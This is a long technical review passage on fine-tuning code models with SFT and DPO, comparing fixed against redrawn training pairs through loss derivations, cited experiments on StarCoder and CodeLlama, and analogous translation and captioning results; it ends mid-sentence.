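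The faster a repeated pair's margin grows, the sooner the pair stops contributing. Suppose that each update raises the margin by an amount equal to the pair's current weight. The margin then reaches 2 after 8 updates, 4 after about 56 and 6 after just over 400. After the 30 updates of a static run, the margin is about 3.4 and the pair's weight has fallen to 3%. A pair of solutions that the model has not trained on still starts with a margin at or near 0.

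However, many redrawn pairs are only partly new, because each solution contributes separately to a pair's margin. Suppose training has given two pairs a margin of 2 each, half from making the working program more likely and half from making the failing one less likely. A later pair that combines the working program from one with the failing program from the other starts with a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.119. If only one of its programs appeared in an earlier pair, the margin is 1 and the weight is 0.269.

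If a problem has 14 working and 86 failing solutions, the working program in the thirtieth draw has an 88% chance of having been drawn before, and the failing program has a 29% chance. Most of the new programs late in training are therefore failing ones. Even these are less new to the model when they resemble earlier programs, because training on one loop-based answer also changes the probabilities of other loop-based answers.

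Larger updates may move the model further from the reference model, a change known as drift, depending partly on the updates' directions. If an update with a weight of 1 moves the model one unit, thirty updates on unrelated pairs, each with a weight of 0.5 and at right angles to the rest, move it 0.5 × √30, or 2.7 units. Thirty updates on a single repeated pair all move the model in the same direction, so the distance is the sum of their weights, which is 3.4 units in the example above. If updates raise the margin ten times as fast, the repeated pair is almost fully learned after the first update and the model moves only about 0.6 units. If they raise it a tenth as fast, the model moves about 11 units.

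Redrawing should therefore increase drift when fixed pairs would have stopped contributing early, and may reduce it in a short or gentle run. This prediction is derived from the loss, not measured, and Gee and colleagues do not report margins or distances from the reference model that could test it. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used for language models, rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, so pairs with small weights can still move the model if all the other pairs' weights are small too.

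The weight also matters for stability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without it could cause the model to degenerate. Redrawing keeps the weight in the formula, but updates would shrink less with fresh pairs than with repeated ones.

### Why the best DPO fit has infinite margins

DPO's derivation assumes that preferences are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, each answer has a numerical reward, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. If 80% of people prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when this difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A larger difference would increase the loss on the 20% of labels that favour the other answer by more than it would reduce the loss on the labels that favour A.

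If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, no label favours B. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward difference then has to be infinite and the best policy gives B a probability of zero. This holds for every value of $\beta$, although $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model close to the reference. The problem can also arise when preferences are noisy, because a pair judged by only one person looks unanimous.

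Collecting more human judgements would reveal the disagreement. But a deterministic test gives code the same pass/fail label each time, so more testing never produces a finite best margin. Redrawing spreads the 30 updates over more pairs, so each margin grows more slowly, but the loss on each of the 1,204 pairs still falls as its margin rises. Only a limit on training, such as the number of epochs or an early stop, keeps the margins finite.

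Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible answers, comparing each pair once. The first answer beat the other two, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the first answer at every regularisation strength they tried.

Speed pairs rank one working program above another, so the DPO loss falls as the faster program gains probability relative to the slower one. With unlimited training on all speed pairs from a pool, the fastest program would end up with all the probability shared by the pool's solutions. Pass/fail pairs never rank two working programs, so they leave room for variety. Redrawing speed pairs would use more of the pool, but the best fit would still favour the fastest program.

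Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement called identity preference optimisation (IPO). For one pair, its loss is proportional to

$$\left(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $g$ is the same log-probability gain as in DPO and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the difference in gains equals $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises again beyond that point. Multiplying by $\tau$ turns the target into a margin of 0.5, where a DPO pair would still have a weight of 0.38. With two answers that start out equally likely, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one a probability of 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, whereas DPO's optimum is 100% in both cases. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast: the squared term keeps the model's probability ratios near the reference model's, and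 DPO's best fit lacks this property.

Redrawing would have a different effect with IPO. Once a pair reaches its target, repeating it produces no update, and if it goes past the target, repeating it moves it back. All the pass/fail pairs in a pool can reach their targets together if every working solution has the same gain and every failing solution has a gain lower by $1/(2\tau)$.

### Probability that moves to unseen programs

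A model could satisfy every pair in its training data and still write bad programs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example. The reference model gives two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third, $y_3$. The training data consist of a single pair in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained model's probabilities for these two are $a$ and $b$, the loss is

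$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model that always answers $y_1$ has zero loss, and so does one that answers $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time. The pair contains no information about $y_3$, which might be a broken program. Xu and colleagues contrast this with PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a direct penalty for drift, which cannot produce the second model because the reference model never writes $y_3$.

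Adding a pair in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_3$ can close this gap. The reference model must give $y_3$ some probability for DPO to use it as a rejected answer, so this example uses reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model that answers $y_3$ 90% of the time has a margin of −0.54 on the new pair and a loss of 1.00, up from 0.69 at the start of training. The pair's weight is 0.63, so training on it strongly pushes down the probability of $y_3$. The combined loss now approaches zero only if both $y_2$ and $y_3$ lose all their probability, which leaves $y_1$.

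Redrawing can supply such pairs because it includes more failing programs in the comparisons, about 25 of the 86 in the example pool instead of one. But a fourth answer would reopen the gap, and a finite pool always leaves some programs out. If all 86 failing samples are different, the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on how many items have appeared exactly once, gives about an 86% chance that the model's next sample will be a failing program that isn't in the pool.

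Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider many pairs that share no answers and a model with a separate parameter for each answer. Any model that gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer some probability, however small, reaches the minimum loss. Nearly all of the probability can then go to answers outside the training data. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a solution but does not rule it out. Redrawn pairs do share answers, but the conclusion also holds for pass/fail pairs because a working program is never the rejected answer.

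These results describe the outcomes that the loss permits, but training from the reference model may not reach them. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a DPO update raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the chosen, rejected and unseen answers start at 10%, 80% and 10%. During training, the unseen answer first rises to about 15%, because the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one gains, and later falls below 5%. A neural network has no separate score for each program, so training on a pair also changes the scores of programs outside it, which may help or harm. In a small synthetic test, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of some answers outside the data, and a code model that they trained with DPO solved no competition problems.

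*What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good answer that is missing from the pairs. Any such rise is a side effect of the other changes. This limitation is a better argument for redrawing than the number of possible pairs. Over 30 epochs, a static dataset would directly raise the probability of only one of the example pool's 14 working solutions, while redrawing would include 12 or 13 of them.

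### How often each pair appears

Even when every answer appears in the data, the frequency of each comparison can change the result. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards among those the model can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears. These frequencies determine where the errors fall, unless the model can represent the true rewards exactly, in which case they make no difference.

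Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The model has one adjustable number, and raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. Training starts with equal probabilities. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that the first is better than the third, but this also makes the best answer less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If all three comparisons are equally common, the same calculation gives about 21%, 48% and 31%, and the average reward rises to 2.17.

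A static dataset gives all of a problem's weight to one pair. Redrawing evens out the frequencies, which removes the imbalance caused by the initial draw, but equal frequencies are not always best. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to account for the part of the rewards that the model cannot represent. In their experiments, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. Their theory assumes noisy preferences with finite rewards, so it applies only loosely to pass/fail labels.

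### Remedies for over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the training loss keeps improving while the model's answers stop improving or become worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, connect it to how well the data cover the possible answers. For a model that gives answer $a$ probability $\pi(a)$, they measure coverage on one prompt as

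$$C = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(a)$ is the chance that the data source produces $a$. Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose the ideal model writes 14 working programs equally often, and the data source produces each of them 1% of the time. Then $C$ is about 7. For a model that always writes a program with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data, $C$ is a million.

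The guarantees for methods that resist over-optimisation depend only on $C$ for the model one hopes to match. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest $C$ across all models, including those that write only strange programs. Redrawing uses more of the stored samples but does not change what the data source produces, so both values of $C$ stay the same.

Barla and colleagues' own remedy, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and gives an answer a high probability only if all of them do. They proved its guarantee for finite sets of prompts and answers, then tested it on chat models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's rose and stabilised when it combined enough models. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Gee and colleagues chose their checkpoints by lowest validation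 loss, but the chat results may not carry over to code.

Fisch and colleagues instead train a separate reward model and fit the differences between its rewards with a squared loss. If a working program gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0, the target margin is 1, so for pass/fail pairs the method has the same form as IPO with a higher target. They also describe a cautious version that uses several plausible reward models and improves the worst case among them.

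A finite target does not control the probability of unseen programs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the data never include a third answer, IPO fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. At $\tau = 1$, probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% have the same loss as 6.2%, 3.8% and 90%.

Adding an SFT loss on the chosen solution addresses that gap directly. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the extra term is $-\ln a$, which is zero for the model that always answers $y_1$ and 2.30 for the one that answers $y_3$ 90% of the time. The term penalises any unseen program that gains probability at the expense of working solutions, so it works against all unseen programs at once.

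The published guarantee for DPO with an SFT term requires a base model that is close to the source of the data. Barla and colleagues tested the method on answers from a mixture of other models, which breaks this condition. PEPO had higher win rates in that test, at 76.1% against 69.7% on Llama and 87.2% against 72.4% on Mistral. A code model's own samples come much closer to meeting the condition, although sampling at temperature 0.6 and dropping problems make the match inexact.

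The SFT term also makes redrawing more important, because on a static dataset it would push the model towards memorising one program per problem. With redrawing, the term is again lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the working solutions in the pool.

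## Experiments that compare fixed and redrawn training examples

Gee and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison of fixed and redrawn examples for a code model. Redrawing helped in every configuration they tried, but the comparison was small, and several explanations for the improvement remain possible. Older experiments on translation and image captions tested the same scheme in more detail and showed that it can also do harm.

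### The StarCoder-1B comparison

Gee and colleagues compared fixed and redrawn examples on StarCoder-1B, the smallest of their four models, in all five configurations described earlier, two for SFT and three for DPO. For each configuration, one run kept the same randomly assigned solution or pair for all 30 epochs, and another redrew it at every epoch. They sampled 100 programs per problem on the 500 MBPP test problems and on HumanEval. All the training problems come from MBPP, so HumanEval tests whether the gains carry over to problems written in a different style.

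With redrawing, the models scored as follows (all figures are percentages):

| Training of StarCoder-1B | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | MBPP pass@100 | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 31.7 | 49.8 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 39.0 |
| SFT, fastest quarter | 17.9 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 14.2 | 24.3 | 39.0 |
| SFT, all working | 16.8 | 34.2 | 47.0 | 13.9 | 24.5 | 40.2 |
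| DPO, speed pairs | 17.1 | 36.1 | 52.8 | 14.2 | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| DPO, pass/fail pairs | 16.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 14.3 | 28.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, both kinds | 16.9 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 13.7 | 27.1 | 42.1 |

The fixed runs had lower pass@1 in all five configurations, and Gee and colleagues report that redrawing also helped at pass@10 and pass@100. They describe the gains as "somewhat more pronounced" for DPO than for SFT. The paper shows the fixed runs' scores only as chart bars without printed values, and the axes start well above zero, which makes the gaps look larger than they are. The paper is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

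A pass@1 gap of a point or more is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the test programs. Each MBPP score is based on 50,000 programs and each HumanEval score on 16,400, so sampling adds a standard error of at most about 0.2 points on MBPP and 0.4 on HumanEval to the difference between two models. Pass@100 is less certain because a single HumanEval problem changes it by 0.6 points.

Luck in training is harder to rule out. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end with different scores, and Gee and colleagues do not report repeating any run with another seed. (The five runs they mention are repeated timings of the sampled programs.) All five comparisons favoured redrawing, which is some evidence against luck. If redrawing had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about 3% of the time. They are not fully independent, because every run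 used the same 183 problems and the same pool, so the real figure is higher.

### Why the redrawn runs may have scored higher

Both runs in each configuration trained on the same number of examples, 183 per epoch and 5,490 in total, so redrawing's advantage did not come from more updates.

The fixed DPO runs trained on 183 different pairs, while the redrawn ones could include up to 5,490. The advantage of redrawing could therefore come from training on more programs, from repeating each one less often, or from both. Separating the two would take a further run that used equally many pairs without redrawing them. The distinction matters for the claim that redrawing reduces overfitting, because a model trained on up to 30 times as many examples may do better even if the model trained on fixed pairs never overfitted. It matters little to a developer who already has a pool to draw from, since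 redrawing takes no extra training compute.

DPO may also have gained more than SFT because redrawing gives it more varied data. In a pool with 14 working and 86 failing solutions, 30 redraws give DPO about 30 different pairs but give SFT only 12 or 13 different programs. If SFT uses only the fastest quarter of the working solutions, it has three or four programs to choose from.

DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model has already learned, so redrawn runs could also have made larger updates from the same number of examples. Gee and colleagues report a single learning rate and do not report a search for the best rate under each schedule. A fixed run with a higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

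Choosing checkpoints by the lowest validation loss adds another uncertainty, because fixed and redrawn runs may reach that point at different epochs. Suppose the validation loss of a fixed run starts to rise after epoch 8 but its pass@1 keeps improving until epoch 20. The rule would then select the fixed model from epoch 8, while its pass@1 was still improving, and compare it with a redrawn model from, say, epoch 30. This is plausible, since Kopiczko and colleagues saw accuracy rise along with held-out loss in their maths experiments. Gee and colleagues do not report which epochs they selected or give loss curves. They also did not measure how often the models reproduced training solutions, which would have been the most direct evidence about memorisation.

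Redrawing may help larger models less. StarCoder-1B solved the fewest training problems and so had the smallest training set, which means it should benefit most if redrawing helps by making up for scarce data. Gee and colleagues trained the other three models only with redrawing.

### Redrawn SFT can still reduce pass@100

Those three models show what redrawing failed to prevent. The table gives each model's pass@100 before fine-tuning, followed by the change in percentage points after each kind of training with redrawing:

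| Model and benchmark | Before | SFT, fastest quarter | SFT, all working | DPO, speed | DPO, pass/fail | DPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B, MBPP | 55.0% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP | 65.2% | −3.2 | −2.6 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B, MBPP | 67.6% | −1.4 | −1.6 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| StarCoder-3B, HumanEval | 61.0% | −4.9 | −4.9 | +6.7 | +9.1 | +5.5 |
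| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 79.3% | +3.6 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +7.3 | +6.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B, HumanEval | 87.2% | −1.8 | −4.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

On MBPP, SFT lowered pass@100 for three of the four models and raised it by one problem for the fourth, StarCoder-3B. On HumanEval, SFT raised pass@100 for CodeLlama-7B in both versions and for StarCoder-1B in one, and lowered it for StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-13B. DPO raised pass@100 in 23 of 24 cases across the two benchmarks. The one decline was two problems, for CodeLlama-13B on HumanEval with both kinds of pair.

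Pass@1 rose in all of these runs, even where pass@100 fell. For StarCoder-1B on MBPP, redrawing made the decline in pass@100 smaller than in the fixed SFT runs but did not stop it.

A larger pool does not seem to have protected SFT either. Training on all working solutions instead of the fastest quarter makes about four times as many programs available for redrawing. Yet across the four models and two benchmarks, pass@100 was higher with the larger pool in two cases, lower in four and equal in two. The comparison does not isolate pool size, because the fastest programs also tend to be shorter and tidier.

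The way Gee and colleagues sampled the pool may explain part of the decline. Suppose a program's approach to a problem depends on one token, and the model assigns the two possible approaches probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, about 91% of the programs in the pool will use the more common approach. If SFT teaches the model exactly these frequencies and the evaluation samples at 0.6 again, the share rises to about 98%. Redrawing preserves this imbalance because it picks each stored program with equal probability, although removing duplicates would offset some of it. DPO may be less affected because a common approach usually appears among both the working and the failing programs, so training raises its probability in some pairs and lowers it in others.

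Redrawing solutions can average out a variable name that appears in one program, but it also reinforces patterns, good or bad, that are common across the pool. The pretrained models often added unnecessary code after the function, such as calls with sample inputs, and most solutions in the pool included it. On MBPP, SFT on all working solutions raised the median answer length from 155 to 252 characters for StarCoder-1B and from 223 to 523 for CodeLlama-13B. After DPO, CodeLlama-13B's median answer length was 116 to 126 characters.

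### Redrawing translations and captions

The scheme was in use before it was applied to code. Zheng, Ma and Huang (2018), in *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, call it "Sample One" and note that it was already common in image captioning. They used it for translation, where a sentence has many correct versions, just as a programming problem has many working programs.

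They first trained a Chinese-to-English model on a million sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it for 30 epochs on 4,667 sentences that each had four human translations (references). They compared four schedules: training on the same reference every epoch, on one redrawn reference per epoch, on all references every epoch grouped by sentence, and on all references every epoch in shuffled order. To test larger pools, they merged the human references into a network of interchangeable words and phrases and used it to generate new ones, for a total of up to 100 references per sentence.

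The scores below are BLEU scores averaged over three runs. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with human references. The pretrained model scored 37.44, and fine-tuning on one fixed reference raised the score to 38.64.

| References per sentence | One redrawn per epoch | All, grouped by sentence | All, shuffled | Different references seen in 30 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
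| 4 | 38.81 | 38.78 | 38.87 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 39.41 | 39.35 | 39.53 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 38.70 | 39.46 | 39.42 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 37.62 | 39.65 | 39.08 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 37.63 | 39.46 | 39.03 | 26.0 |

With four references, redrawing beat the fixed reference by only 0.17 points. With ten, the gap was 0.77 points, and redrawing nearly matched training on all the references. With 50 or 100, redrawing lost almost all the benefit of fine-tuning, while training on all the references still helped.

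The schedules involved different amounts of training. Thirty epochs contain about 140,000 examples with one reference per sentence, whether fixed or redrawn, and 14 million with all 100 references. Zheng and colleagues chose the best of three batch sizes for each method, so the exact numbers of updates are unclear, but redrawing had at most about 1,400 and training on all 100 references had at least 35,000. Part of the 1.8-point gap at 100 references could therefore come from the extra training. At four references, redrawing matched the other schedules with a quarter of the examples, which is a rather good result for it.

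Redrawing from 100 references did worse than repeating a single one. Both runs used the same number of examples, so unequal training cannot explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the references vary too much from epoch to epoch. The quality of the references probably matters too. If each set of 100 includes the four human translations, a redrawn run uses a human translation of each sentence about 1.2 times in 30 epochs, whereas the fixed run uses one in every epoch.

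Results from a cruder method of generating references support this explanation. The method merged identical words even when their meanings differed, so it could produce sentences such as "Two elephants try to a small entry". With ten references per sentence, switching from the better references to the cruder ones lowered the score by 1.9 points for redrawing (from 39.41 to 37.48), but by only 0.4 for the shuffled schedule. Bad references seem to have hurt redrawing much more, perhaps because a bad one replaces a good one for a whole epoch. Wrong programs that pass weak tests could do similar damage, although tests filter programs more strictly than Zheng and colleagues could filter translations.

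The captioning experiment used far more data, with 113,287 images and five human captions for each. Training ran for 100 epochs. On the test images, training with one fixed caption per image gave a BLEU score of 26.70, redrawing gave 28.67 and shuffling all five captions gave 30.94. Redrawing therefore achieved a little under half of the gain from shuffling, with a fifth as many training examples.

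Larger pools did not hurt redrawing in the captioning runs. Its validation score rose from 29.03 with five captions to 30.98 with ten and 31.07 with 50, the same score as shuffling with 50. The captioning runs with redrawing used about 80 times as many examples as the translation runs, which suggests that redrawing from a large, noisy pool needs a long run. Thirty epochs on 183 problems is a very short run, although StarCoder-1B had already learned to write programs before that training began.

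Another translation experiment matches the fixed and fresh examples more closely. Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used a model that paraphrases English sentences. In one set-up, they sampled one paraphrase of each reference before training and added it to the data. In another, they sampled a new paraphrase each time the sentence came up and used it in place of the original reference about half the time.

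Fresh paraphrases gave better translations on all 12 datasets, by 1.3 BLEU points on average. The gains tended to be larger where data was scarce:

| Source language | Sentence pairs | No paraphrases | One sampled paraphrase, fixed | New paraphrase each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 8,000 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Indonesian | 8,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Catalan | 15,000 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
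| Dutch | 32,000 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| Macedonian | 44,000 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| Tagalog | 46,000 | 32.5 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

Paraphrases made the Tagalog translations worse, and sampling new ones recovered only part of the loss. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one on StarCoder-1B, because the model that received fresh paraphrases saw many more different sentences. Still, it shows that sampled targets can be more useful when they change during training, and that the advantage can be large on small datasets. Khayrallah and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs, long enough for a fixed paraphrase to repeat many times.

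### How the benefit changes during training

Ni and colleagues tracked when a model trained on fixed examples begins to deteriorate, which none of the translation results show. They did this in the maths experiments described earlier, where the model trained on a growing collection of its own programs.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-Neo 125M for about 145 epochs. When the model trained only on the reference solution, pass@1 and pass@5 generally kept improving, while pass@k for larger $k$ peaked in the early epochs and then fell. When it also trained on extra programs, pass@5, pass@10 and pass@20 held steady or kept rising. Pass@50 and pass@100 still fell late in training, but in later comparisons they remained well above the scores of the model trained only on the reference solution.

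Ni and colleagues needed surprisingly few extra programs to make this difference. When they stored only fully correct solutions, they ended with an average of 1.76 programs per problem, including the original reference. Pass@100 was 32.3%, compared with 22.7% for training on the reference alone. Adding partially correct solutions raised it to 35.0%. Training with and without the extra programs used the same number of updates, but with them each update could average over several programs, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of less repetition.

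The gain also depends on when training stops. Ni and colleagues measured every pass@k on the checkpoint with the best pass@1, and by then pass@100 for the single-reference model had already declined. When they instead picked the best checkpoint for pass@50 or pass@100, the extra solutions brought no improvement. A developer who cares mainly about pass@100 could have done equally well without the extra solutions by stopping earlier.

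Ni and colleagues attribute this to the early stage of training, when the model had found few additional solutions. A pool built before training avoids this problem because redrawing can use all of it from the first epoch. Redrawing from such a pool might therefore raise the peak as well as slow the decline. The StarCoder-1B comparison includes only one checkpoint per run, so it cannot show whether this happens.

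### How many variants a model needs, and how different they should be

Evidence from pretraining suggests that redrawing adds little when a static dataset already contains several versions of each example. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) tested this on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In the static version, every text had ten different patterns of hidden words, and each pattern came up four times in 40 epochs. In the dynamic version, the software chose a new pattern each time it used a text.

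The median scores over five seeds hardly differed between static and dynamic masking. Dynamic masking scored slightly higher on question answering (78.7 versus 78.3) and on classifying the sentiment of sentences (92.9 versus 92.5), but slightly lower on judging whether one sentence follows from another (84.0 versus 84.3). The model was trained on much more text than is used to fine-tune a code model, and masking changes which words are hidden but doesn't provide a different correct answer. Even so, the result is a reason to expect redrawing to help less when the static dataset has ten solutions per problem than when it has one.

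For code, Gureja and colleagues varied the number of solutions per problem while keeping the set of problems fixed. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached a higher average pass@1 when trained on two or five solutions per problem than on one, averaged over three seeds. This supports storing several solutions, but it does not test redrawing because the solutions stayed the same between epochs.

More solutions help less if they resemble one another. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five of its own solutions per problem, without checking whether they worked. In one version, the model wrote the five independently, as in Gee and colleagues' pool. In another, each prompt included the previous attempts and asked for a different solution. The researchers removed those attempts from the prompt before training so the model would learn to produce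 the same variety unprompted.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the two benchmarks with stricter tests, while DS-1000 is a separate set of 1,000 data-science problems. The table gives the change in pass@100 from the model before fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent solutions | +0.7 | +1.8 | −3.4 |
| The same five, with a new random prefix each time | +1.0 | +2.5 | −2.4 |
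| Five deliberately different solutions | +10.8 | +12.5 | +12.4 |

These tests used the same problems for training and evaluation, but the gains persisted when Fithian and colleagues trained the models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. On MBPP+, pass@100 on the unseen half rose from 75.1% to 88.1%. The training also lowered pass@1, by about 2 points on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and by 6 on DS-1000.

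The random prefix, the part of this experiment closest to redrawing, changed the prompt at every presentation but kept the solutions the same. It added no more than a point to the results for independent solutions. Redrawing the solutions might help more, but only if the pool contains substantially different ones. Fithian and colleagues compared the structure of working programs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical syntax trees. Before fine-tuning, the model's working programs for a HumanEval+ problem differed by an average of only 0.072. Training on independent solutions reduced this to 0.043, and training on deliberately different ones raised it to 0.264. When a model's samples start out this similar, changing how it generates the pool will probably matter more than changing which solution it trains on in each epoch.

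## How code models get worse under preference training

Redrawing can only prevent damage caused by repeatedly training on too few solutions. Some of the best-known failures of preference training happened within a single epoch, before any pair had repeated. Other failures have several possible causes, and knowing the number of epochs, the source of the solutions and the starting model helps to distinguish between those causes.

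### Collapse after one epoch of DPO

Xu and colleagues reported an early and severe failure in 2024. They trained CodeLlama-34B on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The researchers ran these on the public tests in the problem description, then submitted 10 of them to the hidden tests.

| Training of CodeLlama-34B | CodeContests test problems solved |
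|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO on supplied pairs, one epoch | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 22.4% |

The supplied pairs were correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. After one epoch of training on them, the model wrote "many meaningless code snippets". In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes new solutions, tests label them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs.

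Repeated pairs cannot explain a collapse in the first epoch. The PPO result also suggests that training on the same problems many times is not harmful in itself. PPO ran for up to 16 epochs, but the model wrote new programs each time, and the PPO-trained model solved the most problems.

Xu and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the programs in the pairs and those the model would write itself. They tested this with CodeLlama-13B on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems that range from introductory to competition level. DPO applied directly to the pretrained model gave an average pass@5 of 0.24%. Applied after SFT, which had made the model's programs more like those in the pairs, DPO gave 12.8%. The starting model mattered much less for PPO, which scored 13.8% from the pretrained model and 15.1% after SFT.

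SFT therefore prevented the collapse, but DPO barely improved on the SFT model. The SFT model alone averaged about 12.7%, weighted by the number of problems at each level. Gee and colleagues also saw gains when they applied DPO directly to pretrained models, which fits the explanation because their pairs came from the models' own samples.

Distribution shift explains less of the main APPS results, for which Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs per problem, and tests decided which ones worked. The table gives pass@5 on the test problems:

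| Model and difficulty | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B, interview | 7.8% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B, competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B, interview | 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
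| CodeLlama-34B, interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT in all nine rows, even though the model had written most of the programs itself. One possible reason is that when none of the model's five programs for a problem worked, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen one. CodeLlama-7B solved only 8% of the interview problems in five tries, so if the training problems were about as hard, most pairs at that level paired a human program with one of the model's own. The model could then reduce its loss by learning to tell human code from its own, without learning what makes a program correct. Redrawing would hardly help with such problems, because the pool contains few or no working samples.

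The comparison may also have favoured PPO, which needed careful tuning. Before Xu and colleagues made three adjustments, including much larger batches, CodeLlama-34B trained with PPO scored 18.0% on the introductory problems, less than half the SFT score. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes but report a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, twice the rate Gee and colleagues used.

Later experiments show that preference training on a model's own samples can improve its code. Miao and colleagues found gains on HumanEval and MBPP for both models they trained with DPO, and Zhang and colleagues found gains with KTO in *PLUM*. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 wrote programs and tests and was then trained on them in rounds of SFT and DPO. Its scores for writing code on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, rose by an average of 19.63% relative to the starting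 model. That figure combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

These experiments used different models from those Xu and colleagues used, and mostly easier problems, so the source of the pairs may not account for the whole difference. When Miao and colleagues swapped the pairs between two models and changed nothing else, scores differed by at most three points. Still, the 2024 collapse is weak evidence about training on a pool of a model's own solutions to short problems, where developers would normally use redrawing.

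### Over-optimisation before any pair repeats

A model can also improve early in its first epoch and then get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of the constraint strength $\beta$ each. SLiC stops updating on a pair once its margin is large enough. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's summary was better than the one in the dataset, at four points during the epoch and at its end.

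As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on about a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

A simple curve fitted the win rates well:

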